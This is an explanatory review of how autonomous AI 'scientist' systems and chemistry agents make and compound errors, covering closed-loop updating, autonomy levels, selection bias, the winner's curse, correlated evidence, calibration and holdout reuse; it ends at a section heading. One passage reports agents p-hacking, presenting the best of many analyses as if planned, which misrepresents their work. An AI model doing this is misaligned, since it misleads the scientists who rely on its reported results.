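# Risks and evaluation of autonomous AI systems for scientific discovery

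## What autonomous discovery systems do that question-answering tools do not

An autonomous discovery system is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, chooses and runs experiments or analyses, and draws conclusions from the results, with limited human direction. Many researchers call it an "AI scientist". Some of these systems work entirely in software, for example on machine-learning research, while others control laboratory robots. A question-answering tool is a generative model that replies to a prompt and leaves all further action to the user. Both make mistakes, but a discovery system can base its next steps on a mistake before any person has seen it.

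Mukherjee (2026) gives a small example from drug research in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, an article for the trade publication BioPharma Dive. A chemistry agent had to find out whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one affecting the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). It made a small error and carried on, and the article focuses on what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) had earlier published, in *ChemToolAgent*, the complete record of an agent making an error on a similar question.

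An agent is a language model that takes actions in sequence, such as running code or searching papers, and reads the result of each action before producing the next. Yu and colleagues tested an agent with 29 tools that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. The agent repeatedly wrote a plan for the next step (thought), called a tool (action) and received the tool's output (observation).

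The question gave the molecule as a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that encodes a chemical structure. The agent picked the right tool, a predictor of side effects, but put the label "SMILES:" in front of the string. The tool could not parse this and returned an invalid-SMILES error. From then on, the agent treated the string itself as faulty. It called a second tool, which rewrites SMILES strings in a standard form, but made the same formatting mistake and got the same error. It then turned to a tool named AiExpert, a general-purpose language model that in this set-up was the same model running the agent. The agent's query mentioned a compound with two types of chemical group but did not give its structure. AiExpert returned a long general analysis that ended by advising caution and liver monitoring. The agent took this as evidence that side effects were likely and incorrectly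 answered "Yes".

Each of these steps is fairly reasonable given the one before it. The original error was six letters and a colon, which kept the side-effect predictor from running on the molecule. Here the result was one wrong answer. In a drug project, the same "Yes" might remove a good compound from the list or send it for unnecessary liver tests, and the project's next decisions would build on that mistake.

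### The closed loop

Discovery systems work in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review of the field, treat this feedback as what distinguishes such systems from AI that analyses existing datasets or automates single tasks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, divides the loop into seven steps: the system represents what it knows, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol the equipment can execute, runs it, collects and analyses the data, updates its model or hypotheses, and repeats the cycle.

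An invented example makes the updating step concrete. Suppose a system has to work out which of two yeast genes, A or B, codes for a certain enzyme, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It needs an experiment on which the two hypotheses disagree, so it removes gene A and measures how well the yeast grows. Say that poor growth has a probability of 0.9 if gene A is the right one and 0.2 if gene B is. The robot runs the experiment and the yeast grows poorly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

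P(A | poor growth) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82.

The next round starts from a probability of 0.82. If both hypotheses had predicted poor growth equally well, the probability would have stayed at 0.5 and the experiment would have been uninformative. King therefore recommends experiments whose outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses.

If the yeast grew poorly but a labelling fault made the system record normal growth, the same arithmetic, with 0.1 and 0.8 in place of 0.9 and 0.2, would give gene A a probability of about 0.11. The calculation would be correct, but the system would base its next experiment on a misleading probability. King describes other ways the loop can fail: a sound experimental design can be turned into the wrong instructions for an instrument, a robot can receive the right command and fail physically, and a flawless statistical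 analysis can answer the wrong question.

The example resembles the work of Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built in the 2000s. Earlier discovery programs had mostly worked on existing data. BACON, for instance, searched for equations that fitted tables of numbers. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Adam ran the whole research cycle in functional genomics, the study of what genes do, using baker's yeast. It stored background biology and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

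Adam's successor, Eve, worked on early-stage drug discovery, screening large numbers of compounds for useful activity. Eve used active learning, which means choosing the next data to collect by how much they are expected to improve the current model. In drug screening, the system roughly tests some compounds, fits a model that relates their structure to their activity, uses the model to pick the next compounds to test, and refits the model on the new results. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm selects the experiments and automated equipment runs them in a closed loop.

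A person can find mistakes more easily in the work of a system like Adam than in that of one like Eve. Adam produced explicit claims about genes, each of which a biologist could dispute. A system like Eve holds much of what it has learned in a fitted model. If some of the screening data are bad, all the model's predictions shift slightly, and there may be no single false statement to find.

### Classes of system and levels of autonomy

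King sorts current systems into four overlapping classes. Predictive scientific AI, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, turns a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output and does nothing else. Agentic systems, which run on large language models (LLMs), plan and carry out research in many steps, mostly in software. Self-driving laboratories run physical experiments in a closed loop, usually to optimise something within a range that people have set. Integrated AI Scientists, of which Adam is King's pioneer, also form explicit hypotheses to explain what they observe, test them, and revise them. (Elsewhere in the same survey King gives a slightly different list, in which a "scientific assistant" under close human direction takes the place of predictive AI.)

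A separate scale, from 0 to 5, describes how much people intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
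| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses results and updates a model within a predefined question | Set the objective, the available actions and the operating limits |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
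| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and runs extended programmes | Take no part in the discovery process |

A plain question-answering tool belongs at level 0 or 1. For four systems that come up often in the literature, King's survey supplies the class, and its descriptions suggest a level, though the boundaries leave room for argument:

- The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research in software from idea to finished paper, is an agentic system at level 3, with some features of level 4 because it also generates its own ideas and writes up the conclusions.
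- Co-Scientist, in which several agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, is an agentic system at level 2. (It is distinct from Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023.)
- Robin, which searches the literature, proposes biology experiments and interprets the resulting data, is an agentic system at level 2, since it has no fully automated way to run the experiments.
- A-Lab, which synthesises inorganic materials with robots and uses the results to plan further attempts, is a self-driving laboratory at level 3.

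The levels do not measure quality. A level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work, so King insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk.

Researchers also disagree about which systems count as "AI scientists". In *A Survey of AI Scientists*, Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) distinguish automation, where AI supports a protocol that people have fixed in advance, from autonomy, where AI designs and adapts the investigation itself. They treat writing a complete paper as the final stage of the process, and credit The AI Scientist with the first fully autonomous loop to reach it. King reserves the name for systems that connect substantial parts of the scientific loop, so a language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify.

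Where a system's loop ends matters more for the study of errors than what the system is called. King's laboratory cycle ends with an updated model, which stays inside the system. Tie and colleagues describe a loop that runs from observation through hypothesis, experiment and analysis to publication. A system that publishes can put a wrong result in front of other researchers, who may cite it or build on it without knowing how it was produced.

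### Five differences from a question-answering tool

The most basic difference is that a discovery system changes with new data. The parameters of a question-answering tool stay fixed between rounds of training, so if an experiment refutes one of its answers, it will probably give the same answer again unless someone puts the new result into the prompt. Adam's probabilities and Eve's model changed after every batch of experiments, and the experiments were run for that purpose. Updating in this way also means that a discovery system can acquire new mistakes from its own data.

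In a discovery system, uncertainty also helps determine the next action: which experiment to run, whether a rough estimate will do, and when to stop and call a person. In a chatbot's reply, a reader can take "probably" as a hint to check the answer. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of chemistry agents, argues that an agent should recognize when a rough score is good enough to rank candidates, when the question calls for a more accurate and computationally demanding calculation, and when the evidence remains inconclusive. These decisions depend on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. If a well-calibrated system makes a hundred statements with 80% confidence, about eighty of them are correct. Bad calibration misleads readers of a question-answering tool, and in a discovery system it also leads to poorly chosen experiments.

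In another record from Yu and colleagues, a probability estimate affected what an agent did next. The agent had to determine whether a compound was a hazardous substance with documented toxicity. A neural-network tool put the probability of toxicity at 7.85%, with a warning that the prediction might be inaccurate. Because of the warning, the agent queried a chemical database through a second tool, which gave the opposite answer. The agent accepted the second answer, which was wrong. Checking a second source was sensible, but choosing well between the two tools would have required information about their calibration, specifically how often each is right on questions of this sort.

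The user of a question-answering tool decides whether its reply settles the question, however confidently it is worded. People also interpret the results at King's level 1, but from level 3 upwards the system analyses its own results and acts on them. The AI Scientist also writes the manuscript and puts it through a simulated peer review. King argues that every claim from such a system should carry a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, the evidence, the reasons for choosing each experiment, the remaining uncertainty, and which contributions came from people and which from the machine. Without a record of this kind, readers have no practical way to reconstruct how the system reached its conclusion.

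The fourth difference is that an error in a discovery system can carry into later steps, because the system uses its own outputs as inputs. An error from a question-answering tool has no further effect unless the user acts on it. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to predict the product of a chemical reaction, check how it had written the product down, and then compute several of its properties. An agent built on a conventional language model, which generates text from left to right, retried the property calculations instead of correcting the product, so its final answer was based on the uncorrected version. A second agent, built on a different type of language model, inserted a correction before computing any properties. *ChemOrch* (2025), a project that generates training material for chemistry models,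 reports the same pattern when a SMILES string early in a chain of steps is malformed, and suggests a rollback mechanism that would detect and fix the bad input before the reasoning continues. If the system controls equipment, a wrong command can also damage an instrument, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

A closed loop can also correct a mistake in a way that a question-answering tool cannot, because its next experiment may contradict the mistake. King adds that measurements can be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the experimenter. In the yeast example, a correct repeat of the misrecorded experiment would raise the probability of gene A from 0.11 to about 0.36, and another would raise it to about 0.72. Undoing one bad result therefore takes two good ones, and a system that has just given gene B a probability of 0.89 may well run other experiments instead of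 those repeats.

Finally, mistakes are harder for a person to notice in a discovery system. The user of a question-answering tool sees every question next to its answer, but in a discovery system the faulty step may lie far back in the trace, the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning in one run. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of agents in drug discovery, describes a record that contains each visible message from the model, each tool request and its result, and the scoring settings in force at the time. The study counts an operational error when a tool interaction visibly fails, for instance through malformed input or a timeout. This measure is useful, but it would catch only part of what went wrong in the liver case. The first two tool calls failed with an error message, but the call to AiExpert went through normally, and the agent then turned its reply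 into a false "Yes". Scanning the log for failures would not reveal that mistake. A person would have to read the reply and compare it with what the agent made of it.

### Where the line blurs

Many current discovery systems are language models inside a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, routes its tool calls and stores its history. The agent in *From Benchmark to Bench*, for example, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that could also answer a student's homework question. A standing instruction tells the model to coordinate medicinal-chemistry work and requires it to base claims about molecules on tool results. Further prompts in each round supply the project's chemistry, objectives and constraints.

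Such systems often do not retrain between experiments. *Beyond SMILES* (Wijaya, 2026) examined six agent frameworks for drug discovery and found that they relied on running an existing language model unchanged, with no way to train a machine-learning model on new data. This weakens the first of the differences above. Eve refitted its model after each batch of tests, whereas a scaffolded language model "learns" from an experiment only in that the scaffold adds the result to its prompt. If the scaffold shortens the history or the run ends, what was learned can be lost. A wrong result that stays in the history can affect every later step until a person or a checking routine removes it. The system still changes its behaviour in response to new data, but the change is stored in text that people can read instead of in the model's parameters.

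Question-answering tools have been moving the other way. Caldas Ramos and Cox (2025), in *Molecules*, present a chemistry agent from the company Edison Scientific with more than 30 specialised tools. To the user it looks like a question-answering tool, but it answers through a sequence of dependent steps, working out which tools to call and reasoning about their results. The agent in the liver case also worked through dependent steps, although it never chose or ran a laboratory experiment. An error can therefore spread from step to step well before a system reaches King's level 3.

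A model can also perform one step of the loop and leave the rest to people. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, which tests how well models read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and choose which compounds to test next. Choosing compounds is the selection step of the closed loop, which the model performs here by answering a question. If a chemist orders the compounds the model suggests, pastes the laboratory results back into the conversation and asks again, the two form a loop at about King's level 2. The chemist sees every suggestion before it becomes an experiment and can stop a bad one. A chemist who only copies text back and forth no longer provides this check, and the model's errors then pass through the loop much as they would in a fully automated system.

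## How errors arise in theory when a system learns, weighs uncertainty and concludes

Some mistakes of an autonomous discovery system come from how it picks its data, adds up evidence and decides that it has found something. They would occur even if the code, the robot and every calculation worked correctly. Human scientists make the same errors, and statisticians worked out most of the mathematics with them in mind. A machine can repeat these errors faster and with fewer people watching, which is why King lists the power to "automate error" among the dangers of AI scientists.

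### Learning from self-chosen data

A self-driving laboratory picks its next experiment by scoring the options. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the score of an experiment roughly as

score = expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk,

where η, λ and κ are weights. The expected information is the amount by which the result should shift the system's probabilities. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, call the size of such a shift Bayesian surprise. They distinguish it from surprisal, which measures how improbable the result was beforehand.

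A large shift in belief can be wrong. In the yeast example of the previous section, the correct result moved the probability of gene A from 0.5 to 0.82, a Bayesian surprise of 0.32 bits. The misrecorded result moved it from 0.5 to 0.11, a surprise of 0.50 bits, so by this measure it was more informative than the correct result.

Choosing experiments for the information they provide also produces an unrepresentative sample. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the resulting bias for a learner that picks M items to measure from a pool of N. The model's risk is its average error over the whole population. Almost all research on active learning estimates this risk with a plain average over the M picked items, which is correct only if the picks are random.

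Suppose a model is tested on a pool of 100 compounds, and its error is 1 unit on each of 80 ordinary compounds and 6 units on each of 20 unusual ones. Its true average error is (80 × 1 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 2 units. A learner that scores unusual compounds as informative might take half its picks from them, and the unweighted average error over those picks would then be about 3.5 units.

The remedy is to give less weight to items that the learner was likely to pick. If q is the probability of picking a particular compound, its weight on the first pick is 1/(N × q). Each unusual compound has q = 0.5/20 = 0.025 and a weight of 0.4, while each ordinary one has q = 0.5/80 = 0.00625 and a weight of 1.6. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 = 2, which is right. Later picks need a more elaborate weight because the learner cannot pick the same compound twice. For the m-th of M picks,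 Farquhar and colleagues use

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1].

This estimate is provably right on average as long as every item in the pool has some chance of selection. A system that always takes the top-scoring item breaks this condition, so the estimate omits what the ignored items would have contributed. Occasionally picking an item at random restores the condition.

Correcting the bias does not always produce a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to data that did not lie on one, the unusual points pulled the uncorrected line away from the best fit, and the weights brought it back. With neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the risk estimate but made the trained networks slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that two biases had partly cancelled, because a flexible network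 fits its training data too closely, which makes its errors look too small, while hard examples make them look too large. This cancellation depends on the relative sizes of the two biases, so a designer can hardly count on it in a new laboratory. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction in nearly all cases for measuring how good a finished model is.

When a system chooses its own experiments, Bayesian reasoning protects it from the resulting sampling bias only if the right explanation is among those it considers. In 1992 the physicist David MacKay noted the bias but dismissed it, arguing that once the data are in, the probabilities depend on what the data were, regardless of why they were collected. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this argument assumes a well-specified model, that is, one that can represent the truth.

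### The winner's curse

Many discovery systems look for the best candidate instead of the most informative one, so they tend to overestimate its value. For example, a system might measure 100 candidate materials once each. Their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the random measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 1, so the measurements have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measurement averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Half of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences between the materials and half from noise, so the true value of the top-scoring material averages only half its measured value, or about 1.8.

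*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here h² is the share of the variance that is real (0.5 in the example), σ is the standard deviation of the measurements (1.41), and κ is the expected lead of the best candidate in standard deviations (2.51). Because κ grows with the number of candidates, a wider search produces a larger overstatement.

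| Candidates | Best measured value, on average | True value of that candidate | Highest true value in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's curse gets its name from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. It attributes the curse to evaluators who don't account for the fact that they are looking at a winner. If some measurements are noisier than others, the noisier ones produce a disproportionate share of the winners, so in a drug screen the least reliable assay would tend to produce the most impressive hits.

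The harm this does depends on how the system uses the number. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a decision maker who wants to minimise regret cares only about true outcomes. If every candidate's measurement is equally noisy, the candidate with the highest measurement is still the best choice, so the curse does no harm to a system that only has to pick a material for the next round. But a system that stops searching once a measurement reaches 3 will usually stop after this first round, although the winner's true value reaches 3 only about one time in twenty.

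A loop that keeps every change that seems to help can also adopt harmful ones. Suppose a change to a procedure makes the results worse by 1 unit, and the test has noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* puts the average measurement error at about 1.53 units, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about 0.5 units. The system adopts it and measures the next change against the new, worse baseline.

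Further experiments correct only some of these errors. If a candidate measured too high, the system tests it again, and the new measurements will probably lower the estimate. But a candidate that measured too low drops out of the search, so nobody finds out that it was good.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again and report only the new value, which averages 1.8. Another is shrinkage, which pulls the measured value towards the average of all candidates (in the example, by half). Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that such Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, the assumed spread of true values. In the example, a system that wrongly assumed a spread of 2 instead of 1 would shrink 3.5 only to 2.8. They propose a less sensitive version. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the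 Winner's Curse*, give a method for computing valid uncertainty ranges for a winner, even when the candidates' measurements depend on one another.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a theoretical paper on false positives from generative AI, start from this form:

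odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a claim has a 10% probability of being true before an instrument gives ten readings, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the readings are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 114 to 1, which is a probability of 99%. Now suppose all ten share one instrument fault, such as a badly prepared reference sample, so the first reading determines the other nine. The ten then count as a single reading, the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability is 18%. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so the system cannot work out from them alone which case it is in.

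Most real cases lie somewhere between. For n readings with a correlation of ρ between any two, Kamitani and Shirakawa derive an effective number of readings,

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the ten readings count as about 5.3 independent ones, and the claim reaches roughly 81%. This figure is only a guide, since the formula strictly applies to normally distributed readings of a common value. No number of readings from the instrument can count as more than 1/ρ, or ten, independent ones. The same limit applies to software agents when they analyse one dataset in five ways or put one question to a language model five times. In the liver example, the agent consulted an expert that was the same model as itself, so the expert's opinion was hardly independent.

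A likelihood ratio can also be wrong for a single piece of evidence. According to Kamitani and Shirakawa, people tend to ask how likely a convincing result would be if the claim were true, and neglect how likely it would be if the claim were false. Their example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. A realistic picture might appear with a probability of 0.95 if the software has used the brain signal and 0.90 if it has not, because an image generator makes realistic pictures either way. The ratio is 1.06, which would raise the claim's probability from 10% to 10.5%. A harder test is whether the picture lets someone pick out the true image among 100 candidates. If the probability of success is 0.9 when the software has used the signal and 0.01 when it has not, the ratio is 90, and the claim's probability rises from 10% to 91%.

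Processing recorded data cannot add information about the thing measured, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. A fluent write-up therefore adds no evidence, and neither does a favourable grade from an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's work) if the judge sees only the write-up. A judge with reference answers or fresh data can add evidence, because it uses information from outside the write-up.

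### Scoring calibration

Whether a system's probabilities deserve trust is something that people can measure, provided they eventually learn which of its statements were true. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. If a system states probability p and a fraction q of those statements turn out true, its average score is

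(p − q)² + q × (1 − q).

The second term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the system's stated probability p, so the system gets its lowest (best) average score when p equals q, the fraction of the claims that are true. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Suppose a system treats readings that share a fault as independent and assigns 99% probability to claims of which 18% are true. Its average score is (0.99 − 0.18)² + 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.80. If it had assigned 18%, its score would have been about 0.15.

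Good calibration is not enough to make a system useful. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a system that assigns every hypothesis a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the true hypotheses from the false ones.

Calibration also depends on which statements one scores. In the example of the 100 materials, a 95% confidence interval around each measurement contains the true value for about 95 of them. For the material that measured best, the interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time. The system is therefore badly overconfident about the result it is most likely to publish, even though it is well calibrated across all its measurements.

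### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayesian updating compares hypotheses with one another. It divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses being considered, and the total remains 1 even if none of them is true.

Suppose a system is estimating how often a treated cell divides, and considers only two hypotheses, 20% and 40%. The true rate is 70%, and 14 of 20 cells divide. This result favours the 40% hypothesis over the 20% hypothesis by a factor of (0.4/0.2)¹⁴ × (0.6/0.8)⁶, or about 2,900. If the system started by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, it now gives the 40% hypothesis a probability of 99.97%, and more data would push that probability even closer to 1. But if the rate were 40%, 14 or more divisions in 20 would occur only about once in 150 experiments.

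Current agents can be built this way. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a scaffold that organises an agent's hypotheses in a tree. A language model assigns each explored hypothesis a degree of belief. These beliefs add up to 1, so hypotheses that the agent has not thought of get none. EpiCompass also labels every experiment as supporting, contradicting or neutral for each hypothesis. This is a partial safeguard, because a leading hypothesis that many experiments contradict should arouse suspicion. But the agent still has to act on the labels, and in some failed runs without EpiCompass, the researchers saw agents recognise conflicting evidence and keep their belief anyway.

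A more direct safeguard is to check whether the leading hypothesis makes the data reasonably probable, regardless of how well its rivals fit. One can also set aside some probability for "none of the above". In the cell example, suppose the system had initially given a 10% probability to some other rate, with all rates equally likely. After the 14 divisions, that probability would have risen to 69%. This calculation is possible because "some other rate" implies a definite probability for the data. There is no sound way to compute the likelihood of a mechanism that nobody has imagined, because it gives no such prediction.

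### A failed theory or a failed experiment

When a prediction fails, either the theory is wrong or something went wrong in testing it. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, describe the underlying assumption that experiments of the same class differ only by random variation. Grouping experiments into a class means deciding which factors are irrelevant, such as which glass flask the robot used. If a factor treated as irrelevant does matter, it produces a systematic error, which repetition does not average out.

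A failed prediction can leave it unclear whether the theory or the equipment is at fault. Suppose a theory has a 90% chance of being true and the equipment has a 90% chance of working. If both are in order, the predicted result appears 95% of the time, and otherwise it appears 10% of the time. If the prediction fails, the probability that the theory is false rises from 10% to 43%, and so does the probability that the equipment is faulty. If the system repeats the experiment on the same equipment and the prediction fails again, both probabilities rise to 52%. The second failure makes it more certain that something is wrong, but doesn't help the system tell whether the problem is the theory or the equipment.

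A control experiment does better. Suppose that after the first failure the system runs a test whose correct result is already known. Working equipment gives that result 95% of the time and faulty equipment 10% of the time. If the control gives the correct result, the probability of a fault drops to 7% and the probability that the theory is false rises to 63%. So a system that picks experiments only for what they reveal about its theories, with no term for the state of its equipment, will tend to undervalue controls.

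Gower and colleagues note that robots repeat procedures more precisely than people, record more about each run, and require scientists to specify which factors stay constant. But some liquid-handling robots cannot arrange samples in the ways statisticians use to cancel systematic errors, and others take far longer to do so.

A system may also make the opposite error and blame the equipment whenever its preferred theory fails. One defence is the principle of minimum message length, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of hypothesis and data. An excuse such as "the pump failed on Tuesday" lengthens the description of the hypothesis, so it is acceptable only if it shortens the description of the data by more. The principle does not settle every case, because scientists also value scope, consistency and fruitfulness in a theory. Gower and colleagues point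 out that scientists disagree about how to weigh these qualities, so the designer of a robot scientist has to choose the weights.

### Many tests, early stopping and rare truths

At some point the system has to say that it has found something. The usual tool is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. A threshold of 5% means that a single test of a non-existent effect gives a false positive one time in twenty. With 20 independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is

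1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and 14 tests are enough to bring it above half. If a system runs 1,000 analyses of pure noise, the best of them will typically lie about 3.1 standard deviations from zero, which looks like a strong result to anyone who sees only that one.

An AI agent can p-hack, or search through analyses until one is statistically significant, without intending to deceive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, argues that an agent is p-hacking if it tries many tests, metrics or random seeds and presents the one that clears the threshold, "whether or not it represents the act to itself". A typical pipeline does not record the discarded comparisons, so readers cannot correct for them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found post-hoc selection in working systems, which reported the best of many analyses as if it had been the plan.

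Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. Suppose a system collects normally distributed data in equal batches, tests for an effect after every batch at the 5% level, and stops as soon as the test is significant. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive is 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. That is less than the 40% for ten independent tests, because each test reuses the data from earlier batches. But the chance keeps growing with more tests, and an automated laboratory can run many of them overnight. If the system could continue indefinitely, it would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

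Even with one test per hypothesis and a sample size fixed in advance, many positive results may be false. How many depends on the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. For example, a system might test 1,000 hypotheses with a significance threshold of 5% and a power of 80%, which means that the test detects 80% of real effects.

| | One in ten true | One in a hundred true |
|---|---|---|
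| True hypotheses | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 80 | 8 |
| False positives | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of positives that are false | 36% | 86% |

This matters for discovery systems because they make hypotheses easy to generate and test. A research group that can run only ten experiments a year will probably choose ten plausible ideas. An agent that can test thousands may include many less plausible ones, which lowers the base rate of true hypotheses. The errors also compound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the system tries 20 independent analyses on each, with a 5% false-positive rate per analysis, and keeps the best result. About 577 of the 900 false hypotheses will produce a positive. Even if the system also detects every true hypothesis, about 85% of its positives will be false.

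*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than other scientists can verify them. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate how quickly false claims can appear. If each analysis has a one-in-fifty chance of looking convincing when there is no real effect, a researcher who runs ten a day has an even chance of at least one false success after about three and a half days. They suggest that other scientists take years or decades to correct such errors, though the curve they use to model correction is an assumption.

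### Long chains of steps

A research project has many steps, and a conclusion may depend on all of them. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. That chance rises to 95% if each step is right 99.9% of the time, and falls to 8% if each step is right 95% of the time.

The calculation is crude because it assumes that every error spoils the result, although many are harmless, and that no one corrects errors along the way. A check after each step that caught and repaired four in five errors would raise the 61% to about 90%. The assumption that errors are independent can also fail in either direction. If errors cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs are free of them. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, as in the liver example.

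### Remedies for reused data

If a system plans its tests in advance, correcting for the number of tests is easy. For 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, so each test must reach 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but the system misses more real effects. However, a discovery system seldom has such a plan. It looks at one result and decides what to test next, so the number of tests it might have run is unclear.

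Machine-learning researchers usually guard against false patterns with a holdout, which is data set aside for checking. A holdout becomes less reliable as it is reused. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. The analyst had used the holdout only to double-check individual attributes, as a careful person might, but this selected attributes whose noise happened to agree in the two sets.

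Their solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and Thresholdout computes it on the training set and the holdout. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The noise and the limited answers keep the analyst from learning the peculiarities of the holdout. In the same experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

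The budget is the main limitation. With n holdout examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, but only if the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about n². The experiment also used looser settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method can use a sample of n data points to give valid answers to more than about n³ questions if each question may depend on the earlier answers. The proof, which relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, constructs an analyst who uses the answers to work out almost every data point in the sample and can then ask questions on which the sample is misleading. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing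 False Discovery* (2014) tightened the limit to about n², which existing methods already reach. If the questions are fixed beforehand, a sample of that size is enough to answer exponentially many.

These are worst-case results. The analyst in Hardt and Ullman's proof knows the true distribution of the data and deliberately tries to break the method. An ordinary discovery system does neither, so it may still get accurate answers after asking far more questions than the theorem's limit, but without a guarantee. The limit also applies only when the data have many dimensions relative to the number of samples, as in genetics, where a study may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

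### Sequential tests with error control

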